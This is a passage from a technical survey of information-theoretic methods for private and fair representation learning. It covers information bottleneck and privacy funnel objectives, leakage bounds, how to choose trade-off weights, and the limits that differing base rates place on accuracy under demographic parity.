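The encoder can drop S because the decoder receives it as a separate input. Storing information in Z raises the compression term, so it can lower the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction. A copy of S in Z doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already has S. If the decoder didn't receive S, dropping it from Z would make the reconstruction worse.

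In the two-bit example, where X = (S, T) and the bits agree 80% of the time, the encoder could output only whether S and T agree. A decoder that knows S can then work out T, so the reconstruction is perfect. This Z carries 0.722 bits about X, and H(X|S) is also 0.722 bits, so the bound is zero and nothing leaks. With Z = T the reconstruction is also perfect, but Z carries a full bit, and the bound is 0.278 bits, which is exactly the leakage. (The bound is exact here because the decoder is perfect and we can set r(z) = q(z).)

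The agreement bit helps predict T only if S is known, because S and T agree 80% of the time whatever the value of T.

On the Adult census data, Moyer and colleagues trained fresh attackers to predict gender from three kinds of embedding. The attackers were 77.6% accurate on Moyer and colleagues' embeddings, 88.8% on those from Xie and colleagues' adversarial method and 88.2% on those from an older autoencoder. Target accuracy was 83 to 84% for all three. In the adversarial method, the discriminator predicted gender badly during training but the fresh attacker predicted it easily, as one would expect from a lower bound. Moyer and colleagues couldn't reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and they say their attacker may be stronger. Their own embedding also leaks, since 77.6% is ten points above the 67.5% that always guessing the same gender would achieve. On the much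 smaller German credit dataset, the results differed little between methods.

### The bottleneck and the funnel

The compression term I(X;Z) has a longer history in information theory, where it appears in two problems with opposite signs. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's information bottleneck looks for an embedding that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(T;Z).

The information bottleneck keeps what helps to predict T and discards the rest of the input. The privacy funnel, which Makhdoumi and colleagues introduced in 2014, minimises I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ r. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) describes the funnel as the inverse of the bottleneck. The bottleneck penalises information about the input, which the funnel is designed to preserve.

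The information bottleneck objective doesn't include the sensitive attribute S, so the embedding Z leaks whatever the target T reveals about S. The privacy funnel includes S but no target, so its utility is I(X;Z), the information Z keeps about the whole input X. This suits an organisation that wants to release data for uses it can't foresee.

| Embedding Z in the two-bit example | I(X;Z) | I(S;Z) | I(T;Z) | I(T;Z given S) |
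|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether S and T agree | 0.722 | 0 | 0 | 0.722 |
| T | 1 | 0.278 | 1 | 0.722 |
| (S, T) | 1.722 | 1 | 1 | 0.722 |

With β above 1, the bottleneck's optimal embedding is Z = T, which leaks information about S. If no leakage is allowed, the funnel's optimal embedding is the agreement bit, which carries H(X|S) = 0.722 bits about X, the most that any embedding independent of S can carry. However, the agreement bit has no value for predicting T.

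When there is a target, Moyer and colleagues maximise I(T;Z) − β I(X;Z) − λ I(S;Z). De Freitas and Geiger (2022) point out in *FUNCK* that Chechik and Tishby had already proposed this objective in 2002, as the information bottleneck with side information. Moyer and colleagues' contribution in 2018 was a way to optimise it with neural networks.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

The older autoencoder in Moyer and colleagues' comparison was the Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues (2015). An ordinary variational autoencoder has the same two loss terms as the bound above, compression towards r(z) and reconstruction of X, but it does not use S. The fair version gives S to both the encoder and the decoder.

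*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) explains that the model treats Z and S as independent from the start, so in theory an encoder that fitted it perfectly would produce embeddings independent of S. Real encoders don't fit it perfectly, so that paper adds a discriminator. Louizos and colleagues instead added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of Z between the groups defined by S. With the usual choice of functions, it is zero only when both groups have the same distribution of embeddings. Moyer and colleagues call the penalty "somewhat ad hoc" but say it works quite well in practice.

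Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, also found heavy leakage from this autoencoder, and suggested that S gets into Z through the encoder's second input. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation. When the encoder sees S, the chain rule gives I(S;Z) = I(X,S;Z) − I(X;Z|S), and the average of KL(q(z|x,s)‖r(z)) is an upper bound on the first term. The loss therefore still penalises the encoder for copying S. However, the second input makes copying easier, and an imperfectly trained network may copy more of S as a result.

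### Conditional versions

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues changed both classical problems so that they only reward information that S doesn't already supply. Their conditional privacy funnel minimises I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z|S) ≥ r. With a multiplier λ in place of the explicit limit, the objective is I(S;Z) − λ I(X;Z|S), and substituting I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) turns it into

I(X;Z) − (λ + 1) I(X;Z|S).

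The ordinary funnel's objective, I(S;Z) − λ′ I(X;Z), equals (1 − λ′) I(S;Z) − λ′ I(X;Z|S). When λ′ is below 1, it has the same solutions as the conditional version. When λ′ is above 1, it rewards leakage, which the conditional version never does, because information about S is also information about X.

Their conditional fairness bottleneck has a target. It minimises

I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,T) subject to I(T;Z|S) ≥ r,

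so it also removes detail about the input that is irrelevant to T. The chain rule simplifies this in two steps. Since Z depends on T only through X,

I(X;Z|S) = I(T;Z|S) + I(X;Z|S,T).

Replacing I(S;Z) with I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) then gives

I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,T) = I(X;Z) − I(T;Z|S).

After subtracting λ I(T;Z|S) for the constraint and writing β = λ + 1, the whole objective is

I(X;Z) − β I(T;Z|S).

This is the information bottleneck with utility made conditional on S. In code, this only requires giving the target predictor S along with Z. The loss for each person is KL(q(z|x)‖r(z)) − β log q_T(t|z,s). It needs no discriminator and no decoder for X, and the encoder does not receive S.

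On the Adult dataset, a random forest attacker predicted gender from the conditional funnel's embeddings with 60 to 64% accuracy, compared with 81 to 95% for the Variational Fair Autoencoder and 79 to 93% for another private autoencoder. The funnel's estimated leakage was about a tenth of theirs. Always guessing the more common gender would have been more accurate than the attacker was on the funnel's embeddings, so this attacker found nothing useful in them.

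The conditional bottleneck has the same drawback as in the two-bit example. The agreement bit scores 0.722 − 0.722β and Z = T scores 1 − 0.722β. Lower is better, so the agreement bit wins at every β, though on its own it carries no information about T. De Freitas and Geiger make the general argument. Limiting the remaining uncertainty about T to H(T|Z,S) ≤ ε is easier than limiting it to H(T|Z) ≤ ε, so an encoder whose predictor knows S can reach leakage at least as low. But a predictor that later has to work without S may do worse, so the organisation has to decide before training whether S will be available when the embedding is used.

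### Complexity, leakage and utility together

*Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) combines all of these problems into one, the complexity-leakage-utility bottleneck (CLUB). The goal is to find the encoder that maximises the utility I(T;Z) while limiting both the complexity I(X;Z) and the leakage I(S;Z). CLUB becomes the information bottleneck if the leakage limit is removed, and the privacy funnel if T = X and there is no limit on complexity.

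The third quantity, the complexity I(X;Z), matters because limiting it also restricts leakage of attributes that nobody listed in advance. The data-processing inequality gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) for every attribute S of the input, so a limit on complexity is also a limit on the leakage of each attribute. This limit is very blunt, because an embedding that picks out one person among 1,000 must carry about 10 bits, and encoding gender takes only one.

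CLUB is more a common framework than a way to avoid adversarial training. De Freitas and Geiger note that its objective is equivalent to the bottleneck with side information, and that its neural version still trains networks against each other.

*Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck for Image Classification* (Gronowski et al., 2022) balances the same three quantities but uses Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order and equals the KL divergence at order 1. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a compression term of order above 1 is still an upper bound on I(X;Z), though a looser one. At orders below 1, the term may not be an upper bound.

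### From leakage to demographic parity

An upper bound on leakage also limits unfairness. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that I(S;Z) limits the demographic parity gap,

Δ = |P(T̂ = 1 | S = 1) − P(T̂ = 1 | S = 0)|,

of every classifier that computes its decision T̂ from Z. A slightly simpler version of the theorem has a short proof.

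By the data-processing inequality, I(S;T̂) ≤ I(S;Z). I(S;T̂) is the average KL divergence between a group's decisions and the decisions for the whole population. For a yes-or-no decision, Pinsker's inequality makes each divergence at least 2d² nats, where d is the difference between the group's positive rate and the overall rate. If a share π of people have S = 1, then d is (1 − π)Δ for that group and πΔ for the other. Averaging over the two groups gives

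I(S;Z) ≥ 2π(1 − π)Δ² nats, or Δ ≤ √(I(S;Z) / (2π(1 − π))).

With Z = T in the two-bit example, the groups are equal in size and leakage is 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats. The theorem then allows a gap of at most 62 percentage points, close to the actual gap of 60. Because this bound scales with the square root of leakage, guaranteeing a small gap requires very low leakage. Leakage of 0.1 bits still allows a gap of 37 points, and leakage must be below 0.002 bits to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points.

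The theorem covers every classifier on Z, not just the ones tested. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared their bottleneck on Adult with the clustering method that Edwards and Storkey had also used as a baseline. With logistic regression, the gap was 8 points for the bottleneck and 7 for the clustering method. With random forests, it stayed at 8 points for the bottleneck but rose to 16 for the clustering method. A random forest could also recover gender from the clustering method's embeddings 98% of the time.

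The theorem does not cover a predictor that also receives S. The agreement bit leaks nothing about S, yet a predictor given both that bit and S recovers T exactly and has a gap of 60 points. De Freitas and Geiger gave such predictors the constant 1/2 instead of S. The predictor is then a function of Z alone, so the theorem applies again. In their tests, this consistently reduced the gap compared with supplying the true S, with little or no loss of accuracy.

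Gupta and colleagues also replaced the decoder. Rebuilding a photograph pixel by pixel is hard, and the bound only needs a lower bound on I(X;Z|S). Their contrastive estimator takes an input x from group s and M embeddings from the same group, one of which belongs to x. A network f learns to give the matching pair a high score, and the estimate is the average of

log [ exp f(x,z,s) / ((1/M) Σⱼ exp f(x,zⱼ,s)) ].

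Because every candidate comes from the same group, knowing S doesn't help find the match. The sum includes the matching pair, so the estimate cannot exceed log M for M candidates, which is 7 bits when M is 128. If Z carries 20 bits about the input beyond S, the leakage bound is too high by at least 13 bits.

### Where the bounds are loose

The theorem guarantees something only if we know an upper bound on I(S;Z), and the training loss usually doesn't provide one. To convert the loss into bits of leakage, we would have to subtract H(X|S), the entropy of the inputs within a group, which is unknown for face photographs. Generative models overestimate this entropy, and subtracting too much can put the "upper bound" below the true leakage.

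The loss also exceeds the true value by KL(q(z)‖r(z)) plus the decoder's error, and either can be large. Suppose X takes two equally likely values, which the encoder maps to Gaussians with variance 1 centred at 5 and −5. Z then carries almost exactly 1 bit about X, but with a standard Gaussian as r(z), the compression term is 18 bits. Moyer and colleagues avoid choosing r(z) by averaging the KL divergence over pairs of inputs in a batch. This average is still an upper bound, but in this example it is 36 bits. A one-bit attribute cannot leak more than 1 bit, so a bound of 18 bits on its leakage is useless.

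A loose bound does less harm here than with a discriminator, because leakage never exceeds this bound. But the encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the gap between the bound and the true leakage instead of reducing the leakage itself. For instance, it can squeeze the two Gaussians together, which destroys utility without necessarily hiding more of S.

The conditional bottleneck offers a way round the unknown entropy. Its derivation shows that I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(T;Z|S), and so

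I(S;Z) ≤ E KL(q(z|x)‖r(z)) − E log q_T(t|z,s) − H(T|S).

T has only a few classes, so H(T|S) is easy to estimate from counts, and the other two terms are averages that we can compute on people outside the training set. However, this bound treats everything in Z that doesn't help to predict T as if it were leakage, so it could certify a very compressed embedding for a single yes-or-no decision but not a face embedding.

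Sampling also adds some uncertainty. *Statistically Valid Information Bottleneck via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* notes that the usual trial-and-error tuning of bottleneck methods does not guarantee that the embedding satisfies its information constraints. It proposes a testing procedure that ensures the constraints are met with high probability, whatever the size of the dataset.

Even an exact value of I(S;Z) is an average over people. Suppose an encoder reveals a one-bit S completely for one person in 1,000 and reveals nothing about anyone else. If S is a fair bit, the leakage is only 0.001 bits. *The Privacy Funnel from the Viewpoint of Local Differential Privacy* (2020) cites mutual information's lack of a worst-case guarantee as a reason to replace it with measures from differential privacy, which limit what any single output can reveal.

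### Funnels against bottlenecks

De Freitas and Geiger ran the broadest comparison of these objectives. For the 2022 version, they trained over 6,000 models on four tables of personal records: Adult, a Dutch census, 30,000 credit-card clients and about 6,000 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset. The sensitive attribute was race for COMPAS and gender for the others. They varied the weights on reconstruction and prediction from 1 to 1,024, used five random seeds for each setting, and trained logistic regression and random forest attackers on the finished embeddings.

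The funnels leaked more than the bottlenecks. The conditional fairness bottleneck consistently had among the lowest attacker accuracies, and on most datasets it had the smallest demographic parity gap, but its embeddings had lost most of the other information about the input. De Freitas and Geiger find this unsurprising, since an embedding that keeps more of X will usually keep more of S. The weights probably contribute as well. When conditional information about X counts 1,024 times as much as leakage, the funnel's objective favours a slightly better reconstruction even if it adds a lot of leakage. There is nearly always more of X to reconstruct, whereas the information in a one-bit target is exhausted much sooner.

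They also propose a compromise, the conditional privacy funnel with side information, which minimises

I(S;Z) − γ I(X;Z|S) − β I(T;Z|S).

It kept a faithful copy of the input while predicting T well, and it could learn from as few as four labels per class. Reducing the size of the embedding also reduced leakage, often with little loss of accuracy. On small datasets the methods were hard to tell apart, and on German credit none learned a useful embedding. The journal version, *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (de Freitas and Geiger, 2025), concludes that the compromise "frequently outperforms existing approaches". The 2022 version, however, reports "substantial information leakage" and no privacy guarantee for any individual.

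### The funnel applied to faces

In *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) applied the funnel to face recognition. They kept existing ArcFace and AdaFace encoders fixed, used their 512-number embeddings as the input X, and trained a second encoder to turn each one into a Z that leaks less about the sensitive attribute, which was gender or race.

They tested two penalties. The first uses the upper bound, with a decoder that receives S. It also trains discriminators that compare embeddings and reconstructions with reference samples, but none of them predicts S. The second penalises the likelihood of a network that predicts S. As printed, the training rule updates both the encoder and this network to lower that likelihood, instead of training them against each other, so the penalty can fall without S becoming any harder to predict.

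The table gives results for ArcFace embeddings with gender as S and a Z of 512 numbers. The attacker is a support vector classifier tested on FairFace, a collection balanced by gender. The match rate is measured on a separate benchmark, IJB-C, and is the share of same-person comparisons the system accepts when it also accepts 10% of comparisons between different people. The rate without treatment is 99.6%.

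| Penalty | α | Match rate | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of S | 0.1 | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Predictor of S | 1 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Predictor of S | 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Upper bound | 1 | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| Upper bound | 10 | 68.0% | 79.5% |

These are poor trade-offs. Accepting 10% of impostors is already lenient for an access control system. At that setting, the upper-bound version with α = 10 rejects about a third of genuine users and still reveals gender four times out of five. The theoretically better penalty also did no better in practice. At α = 1, the predictor of S gave a higher match rate and made the attacker less successful.

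The results for race on the Morph dataset were even worse. With the predictor penalty at α = 10, the match rate fell to 60.1% and the attacker still identified race 99.7% of the time, so the penalty had removed much of the identity information but almost none of the information about race.

It's hard to say how much sensitive information the treatment itself removed. On FairFace, the attacker predicted race with 75.3% accuracy from the original embeddings and 94.5% after treatment with the predictor penalty at α = 0.1. The second encoder works only from the original embedding, so it can't have added information about race, and the two figures must come from different attackers or test conditions.

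The leakage estimates can also be too low. Razeghi and colleagues estimate that the treated embedding in the 94.5% case carries 1.09 bits about race. But race in FairFace has six classes and an entropy of about 2.5 bits. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain S can be when an attacker is usually right, and it implies that Z must carry at least 2.08 bits for an attacker to reach 94.5% accuracy. The estimate comes from a neural network trained to find a lower bound on mutual information, and it missed about half of the leakage.

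## What does the trade-off parameter control?

The trade-off parameter sets a price on leakage. Suppose an organisation wants as much utility as possible with at most ε bits of leakage. Let U(ε) be the highest utility that any encoder reaches within this limit. The graph of U is the trade-off curve. Most methods don't work with the limit directly. They maximise a weighted sum,

I(T;Z) − λ I(S;Z),

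which on the curve equals U(ε) − λε. Where the curve is smooth, this is largest at the point where the slope U′(ε) equals λ. Mathematicians call such a parameter a Lagrange multiplier, and it works as an exchange rate: at the optimum, removing a little more leakage costs λ times as much utility. With λ = 2, removing another 0.01 bits of leakage costs about 0.02 bits of information about the target.

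How much the embedding leaks and how much utility it keeps depend on the shape of the trade-off curve as well as on λ. We can work out this curve exactly in the two-bit example.

### The exact curve for two bits

In this example, S and T are fair bits that agree 80% of the time, and Z = T leaks 0.278 bits about S. To leak less, the encoder, which takes both bits as input, has to withhold T in some of the cases where they agree. The best encoder always sends T when S and T differ. When they agree, it sends T with probability r and a blank otherwise.

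A blank reveals nothing about either bit, since (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely to produce it. The other outputs occur with probability u = 0.2 + 0.8r and reveal T exactly, so I(T;Z) = u. Given such an output, S equals Z with probability p = 0.8r/u, so

I(S;Z) = u (1 − h(p)).

Differentiating with respect to u shows that each extra bit of utility adds log₂(2p) bits of leakage. At the optimum, the utility gain equals the leakage penalty, so λ log₂(2p) = 1, or p = 2^(1/λ − 1). By convexity, no other encoder does better, however many outputs it uses.

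| r | λ | I(T;Z) | I(S;Z) | Target accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1.47 | 1.0 | 0.278 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.8 | 0.151 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 0.6 | 0.049 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | infinity | 0.4 | 0 | 70% | 50% |

At λ = 0 the encoder has no reason to leave out a copy of S, so even a tiny penalty can cut the leakage from 1 bit to 0.278. Raising λ from there to 1.47 changes nothing, so someone who tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 might conclude that the penalty was broken. Razeghi and colleagues restrict the weights on both compression and leakage to between 0 and 1, because larger ones may lead to a trivial embedding. This limit is right for compression, since Z can't carry more information about T than about X. But in this example a leakage weight of at most 1 would never move the encoder away from Z = T, and even a huge one doesn't make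 the embedding trivial, since 0.4 bits of utility remain.

No finite λ removes all the leakage here. As p approaches 50%, the last traces of leakage become more and more expensive to remove. At λ = 10 the embedding still leaks 0.0016 bits, and an attacker is right 51.5% of the time. (This isn't true of every dataset. If S and T are the same bit, utility equals leakage, and any λ above 1 removes both.)

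The curve also has a different shape in bits than in accuracy. Lowering r from 1 to 0.75 loses 0.2 bits of utility and removes 0.127 bits of leakage, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 loses the same amount of utility and removes only 0.049 bits of leakage. In accuracy, reducing the attacker's score by one percentage point lowers the target score by exactly one point. No encoder can improve on this, because an attacker can use the target prediction as a guess for S. S and T differ only 20% of the time, so the guess is at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the target prediction. A plot of accuracies would therefore be a straight line, and would not show that the utility lost per bit of leakage removed rises as leakage falls.

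### Why a good value for one dataset is a bad value for another

The effect of λ depends heavily on how strongly S and T are correlated. At λ = 2, if the two bits agree 60% of the time, the best encoder sends T every time and keeps the full bit of utility. With everything else unchanged, it keeps 0.68 bits at 80% agreement and 0.17 bits at 95%.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the number of sensitive classes. Leakage can be as large as H(S), the entropy of the sensitive label, which is at most 1 bit for a two-class gender label but about 13 bits for the 10,177 identities in CelebA, if they are equally common. The same weight can therefore produce a penalty 13 times as large, while the utility of a yes-or-no target is still at most 1 bit. Dividing each term by the entropy of its label would put them on a common scale, but it would not remove the effect of correlation between the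 target and sensitive labels.

Different papers also attach the weight to different terms. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a weight of λ in the original objective of their conditional funnel corresponds to λ + 1 in the version they train and to λ/(λ + 1) in the ordinary privacy funnel. The same embedding can have a weight of 9, 10 or 0.9, depending on the objective. All three weights multiply the information the encoder should keep, so raising them increases leakage instead of reducing it.

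Training also changes the effect of λ. If a discriminator consistently detects only half of the leakage, the encoder behaves as if λ were half as large. The learning rate and the number of discriminator updates can also change λ's effect. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tried two methods on the Adult data in which raising the weight at least 400-fold had little effect on target accuracy.

Recent experiments with fairness penalties on classifiers are consistent with this. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy stays fairly stable at small and moderate λ, then falls visibly from a point that depends on the dataset and the fairness measure. *FairLRF* (2025), which makes models fairer by factorising their weight matrices, reports that the best value of its parameter varies between experiments and finds no general rule for choosing it.

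### Points that a weighted sum misses

Maximising a weighted sum selects the point where a straight line of slope λ, lowered onto the curve, first touches it. No value of λ selects the bottom of a dent in the curve, and if the line lands on a straight stretch, all the points on that stretch maximise the sum equally.

The trade-off curve has no inward dents if encoders may use randomness. Suppose an encoder flips a coin to choose between two encoding rules and includes the result in Z. Its utility and leakage are then averages of the two rules' values, weighted by the coin's odds, so varying the odds reaches every point on the straight line between the two rules' points.

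A deterministic encoder can't do this because it always gives the same output for the same input. In the two-bit example, it can only sort the four possible inputs into groups. The best deterministic encoder is Z = T up to λ = 3.6 and a constant beyond that. Another encoder sends T when the bits differ and a blank when they agree, which gives 0.2 bits of utility and 0.2 bits of leakage. It is the best deterministic encoder under a leakage limit of 0.2 bits, but no value of λ selects it. Photographs can be grouped in far more ways, so the gaps should be smaller there.

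Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues warn that the weighted sum may give suboptimal solutions to their funnel and bottleneck, because neither problem is convex in the encoder's probabilities. The coin flip removes this problem for an encoder that can use any distribution. Their own encoder is restricted to adding Gaussian noise of the same size to every embedding, so the warning still applies to it.

Straight stretches of the trade-off curve are a problem even for random encoders. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies the information bottleneck with the weight on compression, I(T;Z) − β I(X;Z). If each input has only one correct label, as in most classification datasets, the best utility equals I(X;Z) until it reaches H(T), so it rises with slope 1 and then stays flat. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the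 same corner point, Z = T, and at β = 1 all the points on the rising part tie.

The same thing happens with leakage if S determines T. In CIFAR-100, an image's class S determines its superclass T, so the weighted sum equals

(1 − λ) I(T;Z) − λ I(S;Z|T).

The best encoder keeps the whole superclass when λ is below 1 and nothing when λ is above 1. This may be why Roy and Boddeti got intermediate target accuracies with entropy training but not with likelihood training. In theory both losses have the same optima, so the intermediate accuracies probably come from imperfect optimisation.

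Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring the penalty and maximising I(T;Z) − β I(X;Z)². On a line of slope 1, an embedding with r units of information scores r − βr², which has a single maximum at r = 1/(2β), so different values of β give different points.

They tested both versions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a noisy embedding of two numbers. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. The switch to a single cluster came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, another case in which training changed the effect of a given weight. The squared penalty gave 10 clusters at β = 0.05, 6 at 0.2, 3 at 0.5 and 1 at 2.

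The intermediate embeddings weren't very meaningful. One run with three clusters put the digits 1 and 7 each in their own cluster and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped them differently. In theory, an encoder does just as well by sending the correct label with some probability and a constant otherwise. An embedding can therefore be on the curve, and so optimal in bits, without having learned which classes resemble each other.

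Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that squaring I(X;Z) is not the only remedy. Any increasing function u of I(X;Z) works if it is strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as it rises. The weight that makes I(X;Z) equal r bits is F′(r)/u′(r), where F is the curve, so if we know the curve we can calculate the weight without trying several.

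If we don't know the curve, we can use the penalty exp(η(I(X;Z) − r*)) with a large η. The penalty is negligible below the chosen level r* and very large just above it, so training ends close to r* for a wide range of weights. In experiments with η = 200, I(X;Z) came close to the targets of 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by type. The same approach should work with I(S;Z) in place of I(X;Z), but it would control the estimated leakage, which may be well below the real leakage.

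### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A regulator or a customer is more likely to specify a limit on leakage, such as 0.1 bits, than a value of λ, such as 2.4. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) built a method around such limits in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*. It maximises I(X;Z|S), the information the embedding Z carries about the whole input X beyond what the sensitive attribute S supplies, subject to I(S;Z) < ε. The method has no target attribute because they assume that users of the embedding will choose their own.

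They show that several earlier methods, including Edwards and Storkey's, approximately solve this problem with the multiplier λ held fixed. The penalty is then λ(leakage − ε), and because λε is constant, ε has no effect on training and "there is no interpretable relationship between the multipliers and a limit on unfairness".

Song and colleagues instead adjust the multiplier λ during training. After each batch, λ changes in proportion to the estimated leakage minus the limit ε. It rises when the estimate is above the limit, so the encoder has to remove more information, and falls when the estimate is below it, so the encoder can keep more. They apply this rule to two estimates of leakage, each with its own limit and multiplier. The first is a KL term that is never lower than the true leakage but also restricts utility, and the second comes from a discriminator.

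The experiments used the Adult and German credit datasets and records of over 60,000 patients, where S combined age and gender into 18 groups. For each of four leakage limits, Song and colleagues compared one run of the adjusting method with the best acceptable result from 25 runs with fixed weights. The adjusting method retained more information about the input, and they describe the saving in computation as almost 25-fold. This somewhat overstates the saving, because the same 25 fixed-weight runs can serve all four limits, whereas the adjusting method needs a new run for each, making the total 4 runs against 25.

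A second test on Adult limited ordinary leakage to 0.1 and also limited two conditional versions of leakage, which correspond to fairness criteria based on error rates. The fixed-weight method started with weights of 0.1 and doubled them until it met all the limits, which took 12 times as much computation as the adjusting method. The adjusting method also kept more information about the input (9.94 units versus 9.34) and leaked slightly less (0.08 versus 0.09).

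The limit applies to the discriminator's estimate of leakage, which may be too low, so an embedding can meet the limit during training and still leak more to a stronger attacker. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the KL limit to users who value a guarantee over utility. A limit can also be too strict for the network to meet. The multiplier then keeps rising, up to a cap of 100 in their experiments, and utility may collapse.

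Song and colleagues also offer a proof that the limited problem and the multiplier version have the same optimal value if the encoder can use any distribution. The proof has a gap because it infers that the objective is jointly convex from its convexity in the encoder and in the decoder separately. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' analysis also implies that maximising I(X;Z|S) is not a convex problem. The coin-flip argument still supports the conclusion for unrestricted encoders.

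Adjusting the multiplier λ doesn't solve the problem of dents and straight stretches in the trade-off curve, because the encoder is still maximising a weighted sum at any moment. On CIFAR-100, λ could swing back and forth around 1, with the embedding leaking too much on one side and losing information about the target on the other. A strictly convex penalty prevents this swinging on a straight stretch.

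### Searching for the right weight

If training were perfect, finding the weight for a given leakage limit would be easy, because leakage never rises when λ does. Suppose weights λ₁ < λ₂ lead to utilities u₁ and u₂ and leakages l₁ and l₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

u₁ − λ₁l₁ ≥ u₂ − λ₁l₂ and u₂ − λ₂l₂ ≥ u₁ − λ₂l₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(l₁ − l₂) ≥ 0, so l₁ ≥ l₂.

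*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses this kind of result for the best possible fair classifiers. It bounds the range in which λ must lie, then uses bisection to find the λ that gives a desired level of unfairness. Bisection halves the range at each step, so ten steps shrink it about a thousandfold.

In trained models, changing the parameter does not always trade accuracy for fairness. In *FairPOT* (2025), where λ runs from 0 for the unadjusted model to 1, some values of λ make both worse than no adjustment. The paper discards those values and lets the decision maker choose among the rest. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) likewise says that there is often no objective way to tune λ. It trains models at 20 values, from 0 to 0.95, and compares the resulting curves. However, it chooses all the other training settings at λ = 0 and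 then reuses them, so models with a strong penalty may look worse than they would if tuned separately.

Another approach is to train once and choose the weight later. The model in *You Only Debias Once* (2025) takes a parameter α when it makes a prediction, with α = 0 favouring accuracy and α = 1 favouring demographic parity. In tests on census-type records and CelebA photographs, changing α shifted the same model between accuracy and parity. An organisation can therefore change its fairness policy without retraining. Privacy depends on which embeddings are exposed, because someone who obtains a person's embeddings at both settings can learn at least as much about S as the leakier one reveals.

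### Limiting leakage of attributes that nobody named

All these methods require values of S during training. A company may protect gender and later find that an attacker wanted to infer health or ethnicity. The compression weight β in I(T;Z) − β I(X;Z) can limit such leakage indirectly, because Z cannot contain more than I(X;Z) of information about any attribute of the input.

*Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training encoders with no information about S and then training an attacker on the embeddings. In one CelebA experiment, the target was gender and the attacker tried to predict whether the person wore heavy make-up. Other experiments used pairs such as smiling and a slightly open mouth. As β rose, both I(X;Z) and the estimated leakage fell. Reducing the embedding from 128 dimensions to 64 lowered leakage further.

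Another experiment used MNIST digits coloured red, green or blue at random, with the digit as the target T and the colour as the sensitive attribute S. The colour is independent of the digit, so an attacker given an ideal compressed embedding would predict the colour no better than chance. A larger β reduced the leakage of colour without changing accuracy on the digit.

The gradual decline probably comes from the limits of training and the approximate compression penalty, which compares embeddings with a fixed Gaussian. Kolchinsky and colleagues' analysis suggests that the ideal curve would not decline gradually. Each photograph has one gender label, so in theory any β between 0 and 1 should give Z = T, and raising β within that range should change nothing.

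Reducing leakage through compression also loses more utility than penalizing S directly. In the two-bit example, an encoder can compress Z = T further by replacing T with a blank at random, but this reduces utility and leakage in the same proportion. At 0.4 bits of utility, this encoder still leaks 0.111 bits, whereas an encoder trained with labels for S leaks nothing at the same utility.

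## How much accuracy must be lost when groups differ in their base rates?

Changing the trade-off parameter moves an encoder along the trade-off curve but not beyond it. If the two groups have different base rates, a theorem limits the accuracy of every predictor that satisfies demographic parity, however it was trained.

Suppose T records whether a job applicant is qualified, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, as in the two-bit example. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor accepts both groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, here 60 percentage points.

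### The proof

Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates of the groups S = 0 and S = 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be their error rates, so e₀ = P(T̂ ≠ T | S = 0). Let b̂₀ and b̂₁ be the shares of each group that the predictor labels positive. The theorem says that if b̂₀ = b̂₁, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|.

The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no variable, this is the difference between their probabilities of "yes".

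The first step shows that a group's error rate is at least the total variation distance between its true labels and its predictions:

|b₀ − b̂₀| = |E[T − T̂ | S = 0]| ≤ E[|T − T̂| | S = 0] = e₀,

and likewise for S = 1. If the predictor accepts 50% of a group in which 80% are qualified, it must be wrong about at least 30% of the group.

The second step is the triangle inequality. Going from b₀ to b₁ by way of b̂₀ and b̂₁ can't be shorter than going directly, so

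|b₁ − b₀| ≤ |b₀ − b̂₀| + |b̂₀ − b̂₁| + |b̂₁ − b₁| ≤ e₀ + |b̂₀ − b̂₁| + e₁.

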